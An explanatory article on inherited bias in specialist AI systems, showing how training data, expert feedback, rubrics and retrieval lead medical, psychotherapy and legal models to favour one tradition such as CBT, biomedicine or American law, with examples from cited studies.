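# Inherited bias in specialist AI systems: how expert feedback and curated sources favour one professional tradition

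## How specialist AI systems are built, and what inherited bias means

A specialist AI system is built or adapted for a single professional field, such as oncology, psychotherapy or law. Most current systems use a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next and can then answer questions in ordinary prose. Developers add guidelines, textbooks, case records and the judgements of practitioners they recruit. Practitioners in these fields often disagree for good reasons. They belong to professional traditions, which are schools, national practices or institutional ways of working that their members treat as the normal way to decide cases. If most of the material comes from one tradition, the system can acquire inherited bias, a systematic tendency to favour that tradition's preferences and pass over defensible alternatives. Defensible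 alternatives are approaches that a competent body of other practitioners supports with reasons or evidence.

A doctor treating an adult with a new episode of moderate depression could offer an antidepressant, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, structured sessions on how thoughts and behaviour interact with feelings), short-term psychodynamic therapy (which looks at difficult feelings in close relationships and the patterns that repeat there), or CBT and medication together. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, accepts all of these. NICE's *Depression in adults* classes moderate depression as "more severe", and any treatment in its table for that group can be tried first. The accompanying discussion sheet, NICE's *Depression in adults* (2022), ranks CBT with an antidepressant first of ten options, CBT alone second, medication alone fourth and psychodynamic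 therapy seventh. The order reflects the committee's reading of clinical effectiveness, cost and practicalities, and NICE asks clinicians to support a patient's clear preference unless they doubt that the treatment suits the episode.

An AI system given this case has to name one option first, and a hurried doctor may not read much further. Evidence narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. Which option comes first also depends on decisions people made while building the system, most of them long before this patient arrived.

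### The steps of the build

Not every team takes every step, and the order varies. Teams usually start with a general model that a large AI company has trained on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. They rarely have a say in what that collection contains. This matters a good deal in psychotherapy, because many projects there hardly alter the model. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Psychotherapy* (2025) covers 69 studies, of which about 74% used commercial models and about 77% steered their models with written instructions. Such projects probably keep most of any bias in the general model.

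The developer next trains the general model further on texts from the field, a step engineers call continued pretraining. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes one system trained this way on 3.5 million patient records and another trained on a mix of such data and biomedical literature. A model trained on patient records learns what the treating doctors did, which is narrower than the range of choices they could have justified.

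The selection can also be automatic, but someone still has to choose the standard. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, cut general web text into two million chunks and, for each of three sets of medical questions, kept the half that most resembled it. They write that the question sets "define what medical content looks like". One set contains case descriptions from the US licensing exam, another contains multiple-choice exam questions, and the third contains questions about research abstracts. They report that the three sets picked out largely different text, which cannot be right as printed, because three selections of a million chunks from a pool of two million must overlap heavily. Still, a corpus chosen for its likeness to exam questions will plausibly contain little of what examiners leave out. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a medical model with a more direct link to its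 source. Clinical guidelines are turned into explicit decision rules and then into training questions, so choosing a guideline body comes close to choosing a tradition.

Next, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Ren and colleagues call examples written or checked by medical experts the gold standard, but note that many teams copy the reasoning of a stronger model instead because expert examples are expensive. The "expert" is then another company's product, which has its own bias that the copying team may know nothing about.

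The development of Therabot shows how strongly training examples shape a specialist system. Therabot is a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, still confined to research studies according to Valley News (2026). Nicholas Jacobson, who directs the laboratory behind it, described two early failures on the podcast Depresh Mode (2025). The team first trained a model on posts from online peer-support forums. When a tester typed that he was depressed and asked what to do, the model replied like a despairing forum user. The team then switched to training videos for psychotherapists. The new model said "mm-hm" and, within a few exchanges, traced the user's problems to his relationship with his mother, whom nobody had mentioned. Only about one reply in ten was both personal and acceptable. The developers then wrote their own dialogues, with a second expert checking each one, and the share rose to nine in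 ten. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the resulting training set as drawing on best practices for psychotherapy and CBT. The new dialogues improved the quality of the replies, which is Jacobson's point, but they also moved the model away from a school of therapy in which tracing problems to the mother is a cliché and towards CBT.

Experts also judge answers that a model has already produced, by comparing two of them or scoring them. When OpenAI (2026) announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of its chatbot for hospitals, it said that more than 260 physicians practising across 60 countries had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs and that their feedback had informed training. The panel was wide, but the announcement gives no breakdown by country or school, so it is hard to tell how wide it was on any one clinical question. The procedure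 for collecting judgements can also narrow the range of approaches considered. In *MedXIAOHE* (2026), a recipe for building medical models that also read images, several models first answer the same question. Medically trained annotators then see those answers, and the evidence of where they agree, before ranking them, so an approach that none of the models proposed has little chance of entering the ranking.

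A related step is writing a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft rubrics for 7,034 examples and physicians refine them. The team then condensed the results into 119 general principles. An editor will probably catch a wrong criterion more easily than a missing one. If no criterion gives credit for mentioning psychodynamic therapy, an answer that mentions it gains nothing.

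Many products also use retrieval, in which the software searches a reference library for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. This keeps answers current and lets users check them. It also means that the professional tradition an answer follows depends on what the library contains and how the software searches it. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026) observe in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* that a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. ChatGPT for Healthcare selects the sources for each question automatically, and OpenAI advertises that customers need no database setup or filtering. This is convenient for a hospital, but it means the hospital may never have examined which sources the library contains.

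Testing comes last, and the developer usually chooses the test. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a model from OpenEvidence, a company whose tool helps doctors search the medical literature, became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions. Each question has one correct option, so a perfect score does not show which treatment a system puts first when several are acceptable. The reach of such tools is growing. Since December 2026, any US hospital has been able to build OpenEvidence into its electronic records free of charge, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026).

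### Preference training, with one pair of answers

The effect of having experts compare answers is less obvious than that of a textbook or a library. Suppose a model has written two replies to the patient with moderate depression. Reply A suggests CBT and explains the homework between sessions. Reply B suggests psychodynamic therapy and explains that the sessions will focus on patterns in close relationships. Both are accurate and equally well written, but a psychiatrist who trained in CBT picks A.

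Preference training adjusts the model to make answers like A more probable and answers like B less so, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. Developers often do this through a reward model, a second model that learns from thousands of such picks to score any answer. If A scores a and B scores b, the usual formula for the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The main model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the model as it was before this stage. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the main model on the pairs themselves.

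Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that learning by example trains a model word by word towards particular texts, whereas preference training works on whole answers and also gives negative feedback about the kinds to avoid. In the case above, the negative feedback falls on psychodynamic therapy. The stored data record only which answer the psychiatrist picked, so nobody who later trains on them can tell whether she thought B was wrong, unsafe, or simply not what she would have done. One pick hardly affects the model, but thousands of picks by people with similar training do, and under some settings the model ends up more one-sided than its raters.

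### Errors, noise, leans and unequal treatment

People use "bias" and "unreliability" to describe several different faults, which need different fixes. The system makes a factual error if it tells the patient that antidepressants take six months to have any effect. NICE's guideline says patients should feel the benefit within four weeks, and a psychoanalyst would correct the mistake as readily as a behaviour therapist would. Outdated material also causes errors. According to NICE's *Update information*, the institute added details in December 2025 of when the first medication review should happen, so a library copied a month earlier would lack them.

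Random disagreement between raters is different from inherited bias. A psychiatrist might score an answer three out of five in the morning but four after lunch, or a colleague might misread a line. These errors go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out as the developer averages over more raters.

Adding more raters does not remove a bias they all share, so a hundred raters from one tradition will skew the results much as three would. Raters with mixed training may instead disagree in a steady pattern that looks like noise when their scores are averaged. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to mental-health prompts, all from general-purpose models, and found that their ratings differed consistently in one direction. Interviews traced this to their different clinical philosophies. *Modernizing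 Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, likewise warns against treating all disagreement between raters as random, since some of it may come from differing views of teaching.

Inherited bias differs from unequal treatment of patient groups, which is what many people mean by bias in AI. Treatment is unequal when two patients with identical notes get different advice because of race or sex. A system that suggests CBT first to every patient doesn't have this fault, but it still favours one professional tradition. A tester can find unequal treatment by changing the patient and holding everything else fixed, but has to change the experts or the library to find inherited bias. The two faults can overlap, for instance when a particular community relies on the neglected tradition, but the term "inherited bias" covers only the favouring of one tradition over another. Neglect of an approach counts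 as a fault only if the approach has competent support, which has to be tested separately.

### How researchers measure agreement

Percentage agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of AI grading, pairs of annotators who had to pick a winner agreed 72.1% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because choosing at random would produce about 50% agreement.

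Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. If chance agreement is exactly one half, 72.1% becomes (0.721 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.44. The study's figure is 0.421 because it uses Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from the verdicts raters gave. Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if one verdict is rare. The same annotators answered yes to a question about completeness only 11.8% of the time. Two people answering yes at random that rarely would still agree on about 79% of items, nearly always on no. Kappa for that question was therefore 0.411 although raw agreement was high, while an alternative measure that depends less on how common each answer is gave 0.846.

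Researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) for scores on a scale. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. Jafari and colleagues cite 0.40 as the usual minimum. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) calls anything above 0.75 excellent, while *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* calls 0.802 good, so it is safer to compare the numbers than the labels. Two details matter for inherited bias. Some versions of the ICC ignore constant gaps between raters, so those versions do not fall when a psychiatrist marks every answer one point lower than her colleagues do. The ICC is also higher for a panel's average than for a single rater, so the average can look dependable even when the individual members' scores do not.

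Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, and can be used with missing ratings and different kinds of scale. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Common thresholds are 0.667 for acceptable agreement and 0.800 for high agreement.

Alpha can also fall below zero, which means the raters disagree more than they would by chance. Suppose two psychiatrists judge four replies, two of them directive and two exploratory. One approves only the directive replies and the other only the exploratory ones, so they disagree on all four. Under the formula that *RedactionBench* (2026) gives for yes-or-no labels, expected disagreement is 0.571, observed disagreement is 1, and alpha is −0.75. Each psychiatrist is consistent, but they are applying opposite standards.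 Jafari and colleagues found an alpha of −0.203 on one of their rating factors. A value like that could be an accident in a handful of cases, but across 360 answers, with steady gaps between the raters, it is better evidence of a real difference in approach.

None of these measures detects inherited bias by itself. Ten psychiatrists from one school of thought might agree almost perfectly, but this would show only that the developer had reliably recorded that school's opinion.

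### When a lean is wanted

Bias towards one approach can be deliberate and useful. A hospital may want an assistant to follow its own protocols so that day and night doctors treat a patient the same way, and so that the advice suits the drugs and staff available. OpenAI markets the ability to draw on an institution's approved policies and care pathways as a feature. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant at a European university hospital that searches internal and regional clinical documents alongside the medical literature. Over five months, 1,028 people used it. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) reports training a small model to deliver only acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT, and the paper's full title discloses this focus.

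Inherited bias becomes a problem when users cannot see it. In the psychotherapy survey, only 32.8% of studies drew on any theory of psychotherapy, and humanistic therapy was especially rare. A chatbot whose makers name no school may still favour one because of its sources, and a patient cannot easily find out which.

A specialist system can also be used in places where its inherited bias does not fit. NICE's ranking of depression treatments reflects cost and how practical each treatment is to provide in England. A system that learned this ranking could give it to a clinic abroad that has plenty of psychodynamic therapists and hardly anyone trained in CBT, where the reasons that made it sensible in England do not apply.

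## How medical and psychotherapy texts favour some approaches

People who ask a chatbot how to treat depression rarely name a country, a school of therapy or a preference, so the system gives its default answer. Training texts set the initial default, which expert feedback can later change. An approach has an advantage if those texts mention it often and favourably. Effective treatments attract more writing and praise, but so do treatments that are easy to study, popular with funders and described in English.

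### From word counts to a default answer

Because a language model learns to predict text, it picks up the proportions in its training text as well as the facts. If a corpus had 1,000 passages recommending a talking therapy for depression, and 700 of them recommended CBT, a model that copied those proportions would name CBT in 70% of its answers. Developers can also set a model to always choose the likeliest continuation, in which case it would name CBT every time. It could still describe another approach, such as psychodynamic therapy, if a user asked about it, because it also learned from the other 300 passages.

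Frequency strongly influences real models' answers, but so do the details of a question. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, across languages. A model can also use frequency as a shortcut. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in one model's training text. Larger countries tend to get more mentions (a correlation of 0.62), so a model could often identify the larger of two countries by picking the name that appeared more often.

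Picking the more familiar treatment would often work in medicine too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how this shortcut fails. The details of a question favour one answer, but the model picks another that appears more often in its training text. For example, if a patient with depression has already finished two courses of CBT without benefit, a model has good reason to suggest something else, but the many texts pairing depression with CBT make it more likely to suggest CBT again.

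The stance of the texts matters as well as their number. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) took 12 disputed or debunked medical claims and estimated how many documents in open training collections supported or opposed each one. In the Dolma collection, about 330 documents endorsed magnet therapy for arthritis, while roughly 46,000 endorsed a link between vaccines and autism. But of the documents that took a side on each claim, 66% supported the magnet claim and only 31% supported the vaccine claim. None of the three models with open training data denied the magnet claim. In both models for which the paper reports the comparison, the share of supportive documents tracked unsupported answers better than their number did.

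The evidence is weak because it covers only twelve claims and a few small, older general-purpose models. Most of the claims were also false, whereas inherited bias concerns approaches with competent support. If the pattern does carry over, a therapy still won't become the default just because it is famous. Psychoanalysis must be among the most written-about treatments in history, but much of that writing is biography, literary criticism or attacks on it.

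Public text is also a poor record of what clinicians do. Jia and colleagues compared how often abbreviations appeared in one hospital's discharge notes and in Dolma, and found almost no correlation (0.15). "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appeared 10,766 times in the notes, but only about 12 Dolma documents used it in that sense. Every model they tested on it failed except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the group. Bigger models generally handled rare terms better, so this problem is probably shrinking, but the imbalance in the source remains. A school that teaches through supervision and private case discussion will leave less public text than one that runs trials, however many patients each treats.

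### Why so much of the literature is about CBT

CBT is well suited to clinical trials because a course usually lasts a few months, therapists can follow a manual, and questionnaires can measure the targeted symptoms before and after treatment. A research team can finish a trial within one grant. Open-ended psychodynamic therapy is much harder to test this way because it may last years, its goals vary from patient to patient, and researchers cannot reasonably keep a comparison group on a waiting list for that long. Funders have more reason to back further CBT trials because earlier ones have shown that such trials are feasible.

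Every trial also leads to text beyond its own report. Reviewers summarise it, guideline committees cite the review, hospitals turn the guideline into leaflets, and health websites paraphrase the leaflets. A careful reader would count all of this as one piece of evidence, but a model trained to predict text has no rule for doing so. Developers who remove duplicates mostly catch copied passages, not the same finding in new words. Journals are an important part of this chain. When Jia and colleagues traced where clinical abbreviations appeared in Dolma, research publications were the largest source, with a median share of 46% for one set of terms and 33% for another.

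Journals tend to publish the more favourable research findings. Driessen and colleagues (2015), in *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder?*, followed up grants from the US National Institutes of Health for trials of psychological treatments. Of the 55 funded trials that went ahead, 13 led to no publication. Adding the unpublished results cut the estimated benefit over control conditions from 0.52 to 0.39 standard deviations. Publication bias inflates the reputation of psychological treatment in general, so it doesn't by itself favour CBT over other therapies. It does help CBT indirectly, because therapies with few trials have few favourable results to publish.

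Psychoanalytic practice has deep roots in France and Argentina, and much of its literature is in French or Spanish, so a mainly English corpus will underrepresent it. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Psychotherapy* found that English material also dominated the AI therapy studies it covered, and warns that translating English datasets cannot replace material from other cultures.

The people who assemble a corpus then choose what to keep. Jia and colleagues found that documents supporting disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and they call for better filtering. That advice is sensible for claims about magnets, but a filter that keeps only journals and guidelines will also remove practitioners' own accounts of therapies that have competent support but few trials.

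Developers who build psychotherapy systems tend to add more CBT. The survey notes that the field concentrates on a limited range of methods, primarily CBT, and its examples include a CBT counselling agent, a dataset of CBT conversations and a test of CBT skills. It calls for more work on humanistic therapy, which emphasises the patient's own experience and capacity for growth. Carl Rogers developed the best-known form of humanistic therapy in the 1940s, so the survey's description of it as an "emerging" framework is accurate only for the AI literature.

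### The dispute over the "gold standard"

This preference for CBT would matter little if CBT were the best treatment. In *Why Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Is the Current Gold Standard of Psychotherapy*, David, Cristea and Hofmann (2018) argue that CBT is the most researched psychotherapy, that no other has proved consistently superior, and that where differences appear they usually favour CBT. They add that its account of how patients change is the most thoroughly tested. They call CBT the "current" gold standard because they expect better treatments to come and think CBT should be the standard those have to beat.

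Leichsenring and Steinert (2017) take the opposite view in *Is Cognitive Behavioral Therapy the Gold Standard for Psychotherapy?* They object that few CBT trials are of high quality, that many compare CBT with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform, and that trials have not shown it to be clearly better than other established therapies. They want more variety in research and treatment. Neither side is neutral, since Hofmann is a leading CBT researcher and Leichsenring a leading psychodynamic one.

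The largest body of evidence on depression supports cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT) much more strongly against control conditions than against other psychotherapies. Cuijpers and colleagues (2023) pooled 409 trials with 52,702 patients in *Cognitive behavior therapy vs. control conditions, other psychotherapies, pharmacotherapies and combined treatment for depression*. CBT had an advantage of 0.79 standard deviations over control conditions, so the average CBT patient did better than about 79% of the controls. Its advantage over other psychotherapies was 0.06 standard deviations, so the average CBT patient did better than about 52% of patients in those therapies, and this difference was not statistically significant in most sensitivity analyses.

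CBT works for depression and has the most evidence behind it, but it is hardly more effective than competing therapies. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, however, a form of CBT in which patients face what they fear without performing their rituals has much stronger support than psychodynamic therapy.

Much of the disagreement is about what "gold standard" means. Researchers can use it for the treatment that new ones must be compared with, and CBT has a good claim to the term in that sense. But a patient who reads it in a chatbot's answer will probably think it means the other therapies are worse.

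### What 41 general-purpose models recommend

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurement of these defaults in *Curbside Chatbots*. They tested 41 models from eight developers. All were general-purpose, but specialist systems often start from models like these. They wrote 19 short cases. Seventeen described conditions such as depression, panic disorder and anorexia, and two described ordinary grief and mild work stress, for which recommending no treatment is reasonable. Each case had three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative and the patient.

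The researchers asked one of five questions after each version. One asked what the model would recommend, and the others asked about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. Every model answered every combination three times, which gave 35,055 free-text answers. Another model then extracted each treatment named and recorded whether the answer steered the user away from it. It agreed with human coders on whether an answer did so (an alpha of 0.83) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.84).

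For each of the 17 conditions, the researchers pooled the answers to the general question and to the question about one type of treatment. They then counted how often each option came up without a warning against it.

| Type of treatment | Options named in at least 5% of answers (median) | Answers naming the leading option (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy | 7 | 84% |
| Medication | 11 | 60% |
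| Apps and digital tools | 12 | 44% |
| Procedures | 3 | 25% |

Recommendations were most uniform in psychotherapy, where the leading therapy appeared in at least 58% of answers for every condition. For borderline personality disorder, 98.5% of answers named dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a relative of CBT that teaches skills for handling intense emotion. CBT appeared in 92.5% of answers on generalised anxiety and 92.1% on social anxiety, and the version of CBT for insomnia appeared in 91.7% of answers on insomnia. Post-traumatic stress was the exception to this pattern of CBT and related therapies, with 92.4% of answers naming EMDR, in which patients recall a trauma while their eyes follow a side-to-side movement. All 41 models recommended each of these therapies at least some of the time.

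The audit does not report the order in which answers listed therapies, so these figures do not show which therapy a model put first. An answer that listed DBT fourth, or mentioned it without comment, still counted towards the 98.5%. For the median condition, seven therapies each appeared in at least 5% of answers, so the models had not dropped every alternative.

Flathers and colleagues expected that models might name a treatment merely because it is common in training data, so they also gave 29 of the models fixed lists of treatments, including one of 69 psychotherapies, and asked them to score each option from −3 to +3 as an initial or primary choice. Models generally gave higher scores to the treatments they had recommended more often. The rank correlation was positive in all 76 combinations of case and treatment type, with a median of 0.57. Of the 132 instances in which a therapy appeared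 in at least 5% of answers for a case, only two had an average score below zero.

The ratings show that models don't name therapies they would rate poorly when asked to evaluate them. They can't show that the preference comes from evidence, because the same training texts also influence the ratings. A model trained on texts in which CBT was praised ten times as often as its rivals would plausibly both name CBT more often and rate it higher.

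App recommendations suggest that models may favour familiar names when there is little evidence. When asked about apps, models recommended Headspace and Calm, two heavily marketed wellness apps, for all 19 cases, including those that needed no treatment. One of the two ranked first in seven cases, mostly where no app exists for the specific condition. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of frequent mentions from the effects of marketing aimed at AI systems or later training.

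The models also cited a narrow range of authorities. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) appeared in 19.9% of all answers, NICE in about 3%, and any national medicines regulator other than the FDA in fewer than 0.1%. The FDA does not license talking therapies, and only about 6% of answers to the therapy question mentioned it. Of the answers to that question, 47% contained "evidence-based" and 26% contained "gold standard", a phrase that specialists argue about. The answers that used "gold standard" usually named no body that a reader could check. These counts came from a keyword search, so they do not show which therapy each answer was praising.

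Some of this convergence is surely deserved rather than inherited bias. American and European guidelines put CBT for insomnia ahead of sleeping pills, and a model that named it in only half its answers would be worse, not more balanced. The convergence is less clearly deserved for borderline personality disorder, because mentalization-based therapy and transference-focused psychotherapy, both on the audit's own list, also have randomised trials behind them. The post-traumatic stress case described a combat veteran, and NICE recommends EMDR only for trauma unrelated to combat. Flathers and colleagues deliberately set no answer key, since experts disagree about many of these treatments, so their figures measure whether the models agree, not whether they are right.

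The FDA may dominate simply because all the calls came from US accounts, in American English, with no country named, which makes an American regulator a reasonable guess. A fair test would repeat the cases in other languages and from other countries, which the researchers say they want to do. They also sent single questions with no added instructions, whereas a hospital product may search its own library before it answers.

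### Recommending a therapy and conducting one

A model may recommend CBT without practising it. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when they act as the therapist. Most of the team works for Sword Health, a digital health company. They worked with licensed psychologists to define ten "moves" a therapist can make in a turn, such as asking a question, reflecting what the patient said, offering an interpretation or teaching a skill. Five other psychologists labelled real transcripts with moderate agreement (average alpha 0.63), and an automatic classifier matched them about as well as they matched each other.

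The researchers then tested three general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra, in two settings. In one, a model received a real session up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. All three asked questions far more often than the human therapists did, and often kept probing when the patient had already said enough to move on. If the therapist had begun an exercise, such as slow breathing, the models continued it.

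In the other setting, where a model ran the whole session with a simulated patient, there was almost no skill building, and the models rarely started an exercise themselves. Teaching and rehearsing skills is central to CBT, so a user could be told that CBT is the gold standard and then get mostly questions and sympathetic summaries instead. That conversation would not be psychodynamic or humanistic therapy either, because both involve more than leaving out exercises.

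Describing the ten moves in the model's instructions had little effect. When the researchers made each move a tool that the model had to select before replying, the average gap between the model's pattern and the human one roughly halved. Skill building still made up at most 2% of moves in model-led sessions.

The study is itself slanted towards CBT, because its human transcripts come from CBT and closely related therapies. Becoming "more human" therefore means becoming more like a CBT therapist. A psychoanalyst would also score badly on skill building. The researchers say that they describe conduct and do not measure whether patients get better. The study compares typed replies with spoken sessions, where a therapist can see the patient's face.

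The result means that a tester looking for inherited bias has to examine a chatbot's recommendations and conduct separately. A developer could balance the therapies the chatbot suggests without changing how it talks to patients.

### When a neighbouring tradition fills the gap

CBT and psychodynamic therapy at least share a scientific vocabulary. Tibetan medicine is a harder test because its basic concepts differ from those of the medicine that dominates training text. It explains illness as an imbalance among three humours, *rlung*, *tripa* and *beken*. A physician looks for imbalance in signs such as the pulse, tongue and urine, and treats it with diet, changes in daily habits, medicines and external therapies.

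*TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can reason within Tibetan medicine. Eight Tibetan-speaking annotators with degrees in the field extracted knowledge about diseases from the *Four Tantras*, the tradition's founding text. Three licensed physicians checked this material and kept 467 of the 506 diseases. GPT-5.4 then used it to draft questions and correct answers, and the annotators fixed errors in the drafts.

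For each multiple-choice question, a Tibetan specialist wrote one wrong option that misuses Tibetan concepts. For the other wrong options, a specialist rewrote the case in neutral Chinese, without Tibetan terms, and physicians of Chinese medicine and of biomedicine gave the answers their training suggested. A model's wrong answer therefore shows whether it misused Tibetan concepts or followed Chinese medicine or biomedicine instead. At least four of five experts had to agree on each question, which left 3,289 multiple-choice and 1,430 open questions.

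Six general-purpose models answered 41% to 61% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With one worked example, the range rose to 44% to 66%. The models did best on lifestyle advice, where the top score was above 90%, and much worse on diagnosing diseases, where no model scored far above 50% without an example. Diagnosis by humours can't be carried over from other traditions the way general advice about rest or warmth can.

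On the open questions, most models wrote fluent Tibetan, scoring 0.83 to 0.89 out of 1 for language, but their content scores were mostly between 0.20 and 0.50. A reader might easily mistake the fluency for competence. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, also graded these answers. Relative to how well human experts agreed with each other, its agreement with them was weakest on whether an answer stayed within Tibetan medicine. The open-question scores are therefore less reliable than the multiple-choice ones.

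Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' errors drift systematically towards outside systems, but their main measure is weak evidence of this. It is the logarithm of the ratio of outside errors to Tibetan ones, and they treat anything above zero as drift. Because two of the three wrong options come from outside systems, a model that picked wrong answers at random would make twice as many outside errors as Tibetan ones and score 0.69, assuming natural logarithms. The models scored from just under 0.5 to 0.91. The top score, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, means that about 71% of its errors were outside ones, compared with 67% by chance. For the lowest-scoring models, the share was slightly below chance.

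The direction of the errors is more informative, because each outside system supplied one wrong option. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, chose the Chinese-medicine option about 1.7 times as often as the biomedical one, while Claude leaned slightly towards biomedicine. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' training texts and to the similar wording of Tibetan and Chinese medicine, which makes a Chinese concept seem an acceptable translation of a Tibetan one. Google's Gemini also leaned towards Chinese medicine, so a model's country of origin does not fully explain which way it leans.

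A follow-up test gives the best evidence that models replace Tibetan answers with those from other medical systems. The researchers took treatment questions that each model had already answered correctly and offered three new options, each correct within its own system, while the wording still made the Tibetan setting clear. Four models chose the Tibetan answer in 72% to 85% of cases, Claude in about 58% and DeepSeek in 50%. Lack of knowledge cannot fully explain the switches, since the models had already picked the right Tibetan answers.

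The researchers then replaced the outside option that each model favoured with one that was wrong even within its own system. Most models chose this wrong option less than 12% of the time, so they were not choosing an outside tradition regardless of content. The exception was DeepSeek, which, without a worked example, chose the wrong Chinese-medicine option in 40.5% of cases and the correct Tibetan one in 24%.

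Chinese medicine, by contrast, has a vast written record, and some models do well on it. An early test, *TCM-3CEval* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), found that DeepSeek answered about 72% of questions on the Chinese medical classics correctly and that American models did far worse. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), 16 models available in September 2025 and 60 practising physicians wrote reports on 60 real outpatient cases. Five senior specialists scored the reports without knowing who or what had written them. DeepSeek-R1 scored an average of 0.67 points higher than the physicians on a five-point scale, and the American models Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 did almost as well as DeepSeek-R1.

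That study also included four models specialised in Chinese medicine. Three scored well below the physicians. The fourth, which the researchers had built from a strong general model, beat the physicians but not the best general models. Adding texts from a tradition to a weak model evidently does not guarantee a good account of that tradition. The specialists also found invented details, formulaic answers and questionable herbs and doses. These faults matter more than average scores when someone is going to take the prescription.

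### Describing a tradition is different from endorsing it

High marks in these tests do not mean that the treatments work, because neither study measured whether patients recovered. In the study by Xie and colleagues, specialists judged whether a report was good Chinese medicine, and in *TreeProbe* an answer is correct if it agrees with the *Four Tantras*. A model should be able to explain a medical tradition accurately without recommending its treatments, just as a historian of medicine can explain the theory of humours without using it to treat patients.

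Whether favouring biomedicine is a fault depends on what the user asks. If a student asks how a Tibetan physician would understand a persistent cough, an answer about bacteria misrepresents the tradition, even if the bacteriology is correct. If a patient with pneumonia asks what to take, the answer should include antibiotics, and the system is not at fault for not putting Tibetan medicine first. A patient who wants to use both also needs an accurate account of the Tibetan remedy, especially so that a doctor can check it for interactions.

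Some approaches deserve thin or hostile coverage, so equal space for all of them is the wrong goal. Flathers and colleagues included conversion therapy and past-life regression in their list of psychotherapies to mark the bottom of the scale, and a model that offered them for the sake of variety would be dangerous. Psychodynamic therapy for moderate depression, however, is accepted by NICE as a first treatment, and its results in trials are close to those of CBT. A system that describes it accurately when asked but never suggests it unprompted is still biased.

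## How legal texts carry one country's rules and one way of reading law

Most national legal systems belong mainly to one of two families. In common-law countries, such as England, the United States and India, courts must generally follow higher courts' earlier decisions, so lawyers work out much of the law by comparing a new case with old ones. In civil-law countries, such as France, Germany and Japan, the legislature sets out general rules in codes, and judges start from the wording of the relevant article. The two families differ in emphasis, since American tax law is mostly statute and German judges also read earlier rulings.

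Inherited bias can lead a legal AI system to apply one country's rules to people who live under another's, or to apply the right country's rules but always read them as one school of lawyers would. Researchers have mostly looked for both problems in general-purpose models.

### What goes into a legal corpus

The amount of a country's law that reaches a training corpus depends heavily on what its courts publish. American court opinions are free of copyright, and one Harvard collection holds 8.3 million of them. Taiwan's courts put anonymised judgments on an open-data platform. German law strongly influenced Taiwan's, but German courts publish only a small fraction of their judgments, so most of their reasoning never reaches a public corpus.

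Pile of Law, one of the two best-known legal training collections, is 256 gigabytes of English-language material, most of it American. The other, MultiLegalPile, is 689 gigabytes in 24 languages, but roughly two-fifths of it is Pile of Law, so a developer who picks it to avoid an American bias will still get a great deal of American text. Much of the rest of MultiLegalPile is European Union law, where a single directive can appear in two dozen translations.

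One experiment gives better evidence of what a model learns than the size of its training data does. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) further trained ModernBERT, a small model that fills in missing words and helps to search documents, on the 8.3 million American opinions. They then tested it on sentences with a legal term blanked out. In the larger of two versions, the share of US legal terms that the model guessed correctly on its first try rose from 53% to 62%. The share fell from 52% to 47% for terms from the European Court of Human Rights, and from 38% to 33% for terms from the EU's top court.

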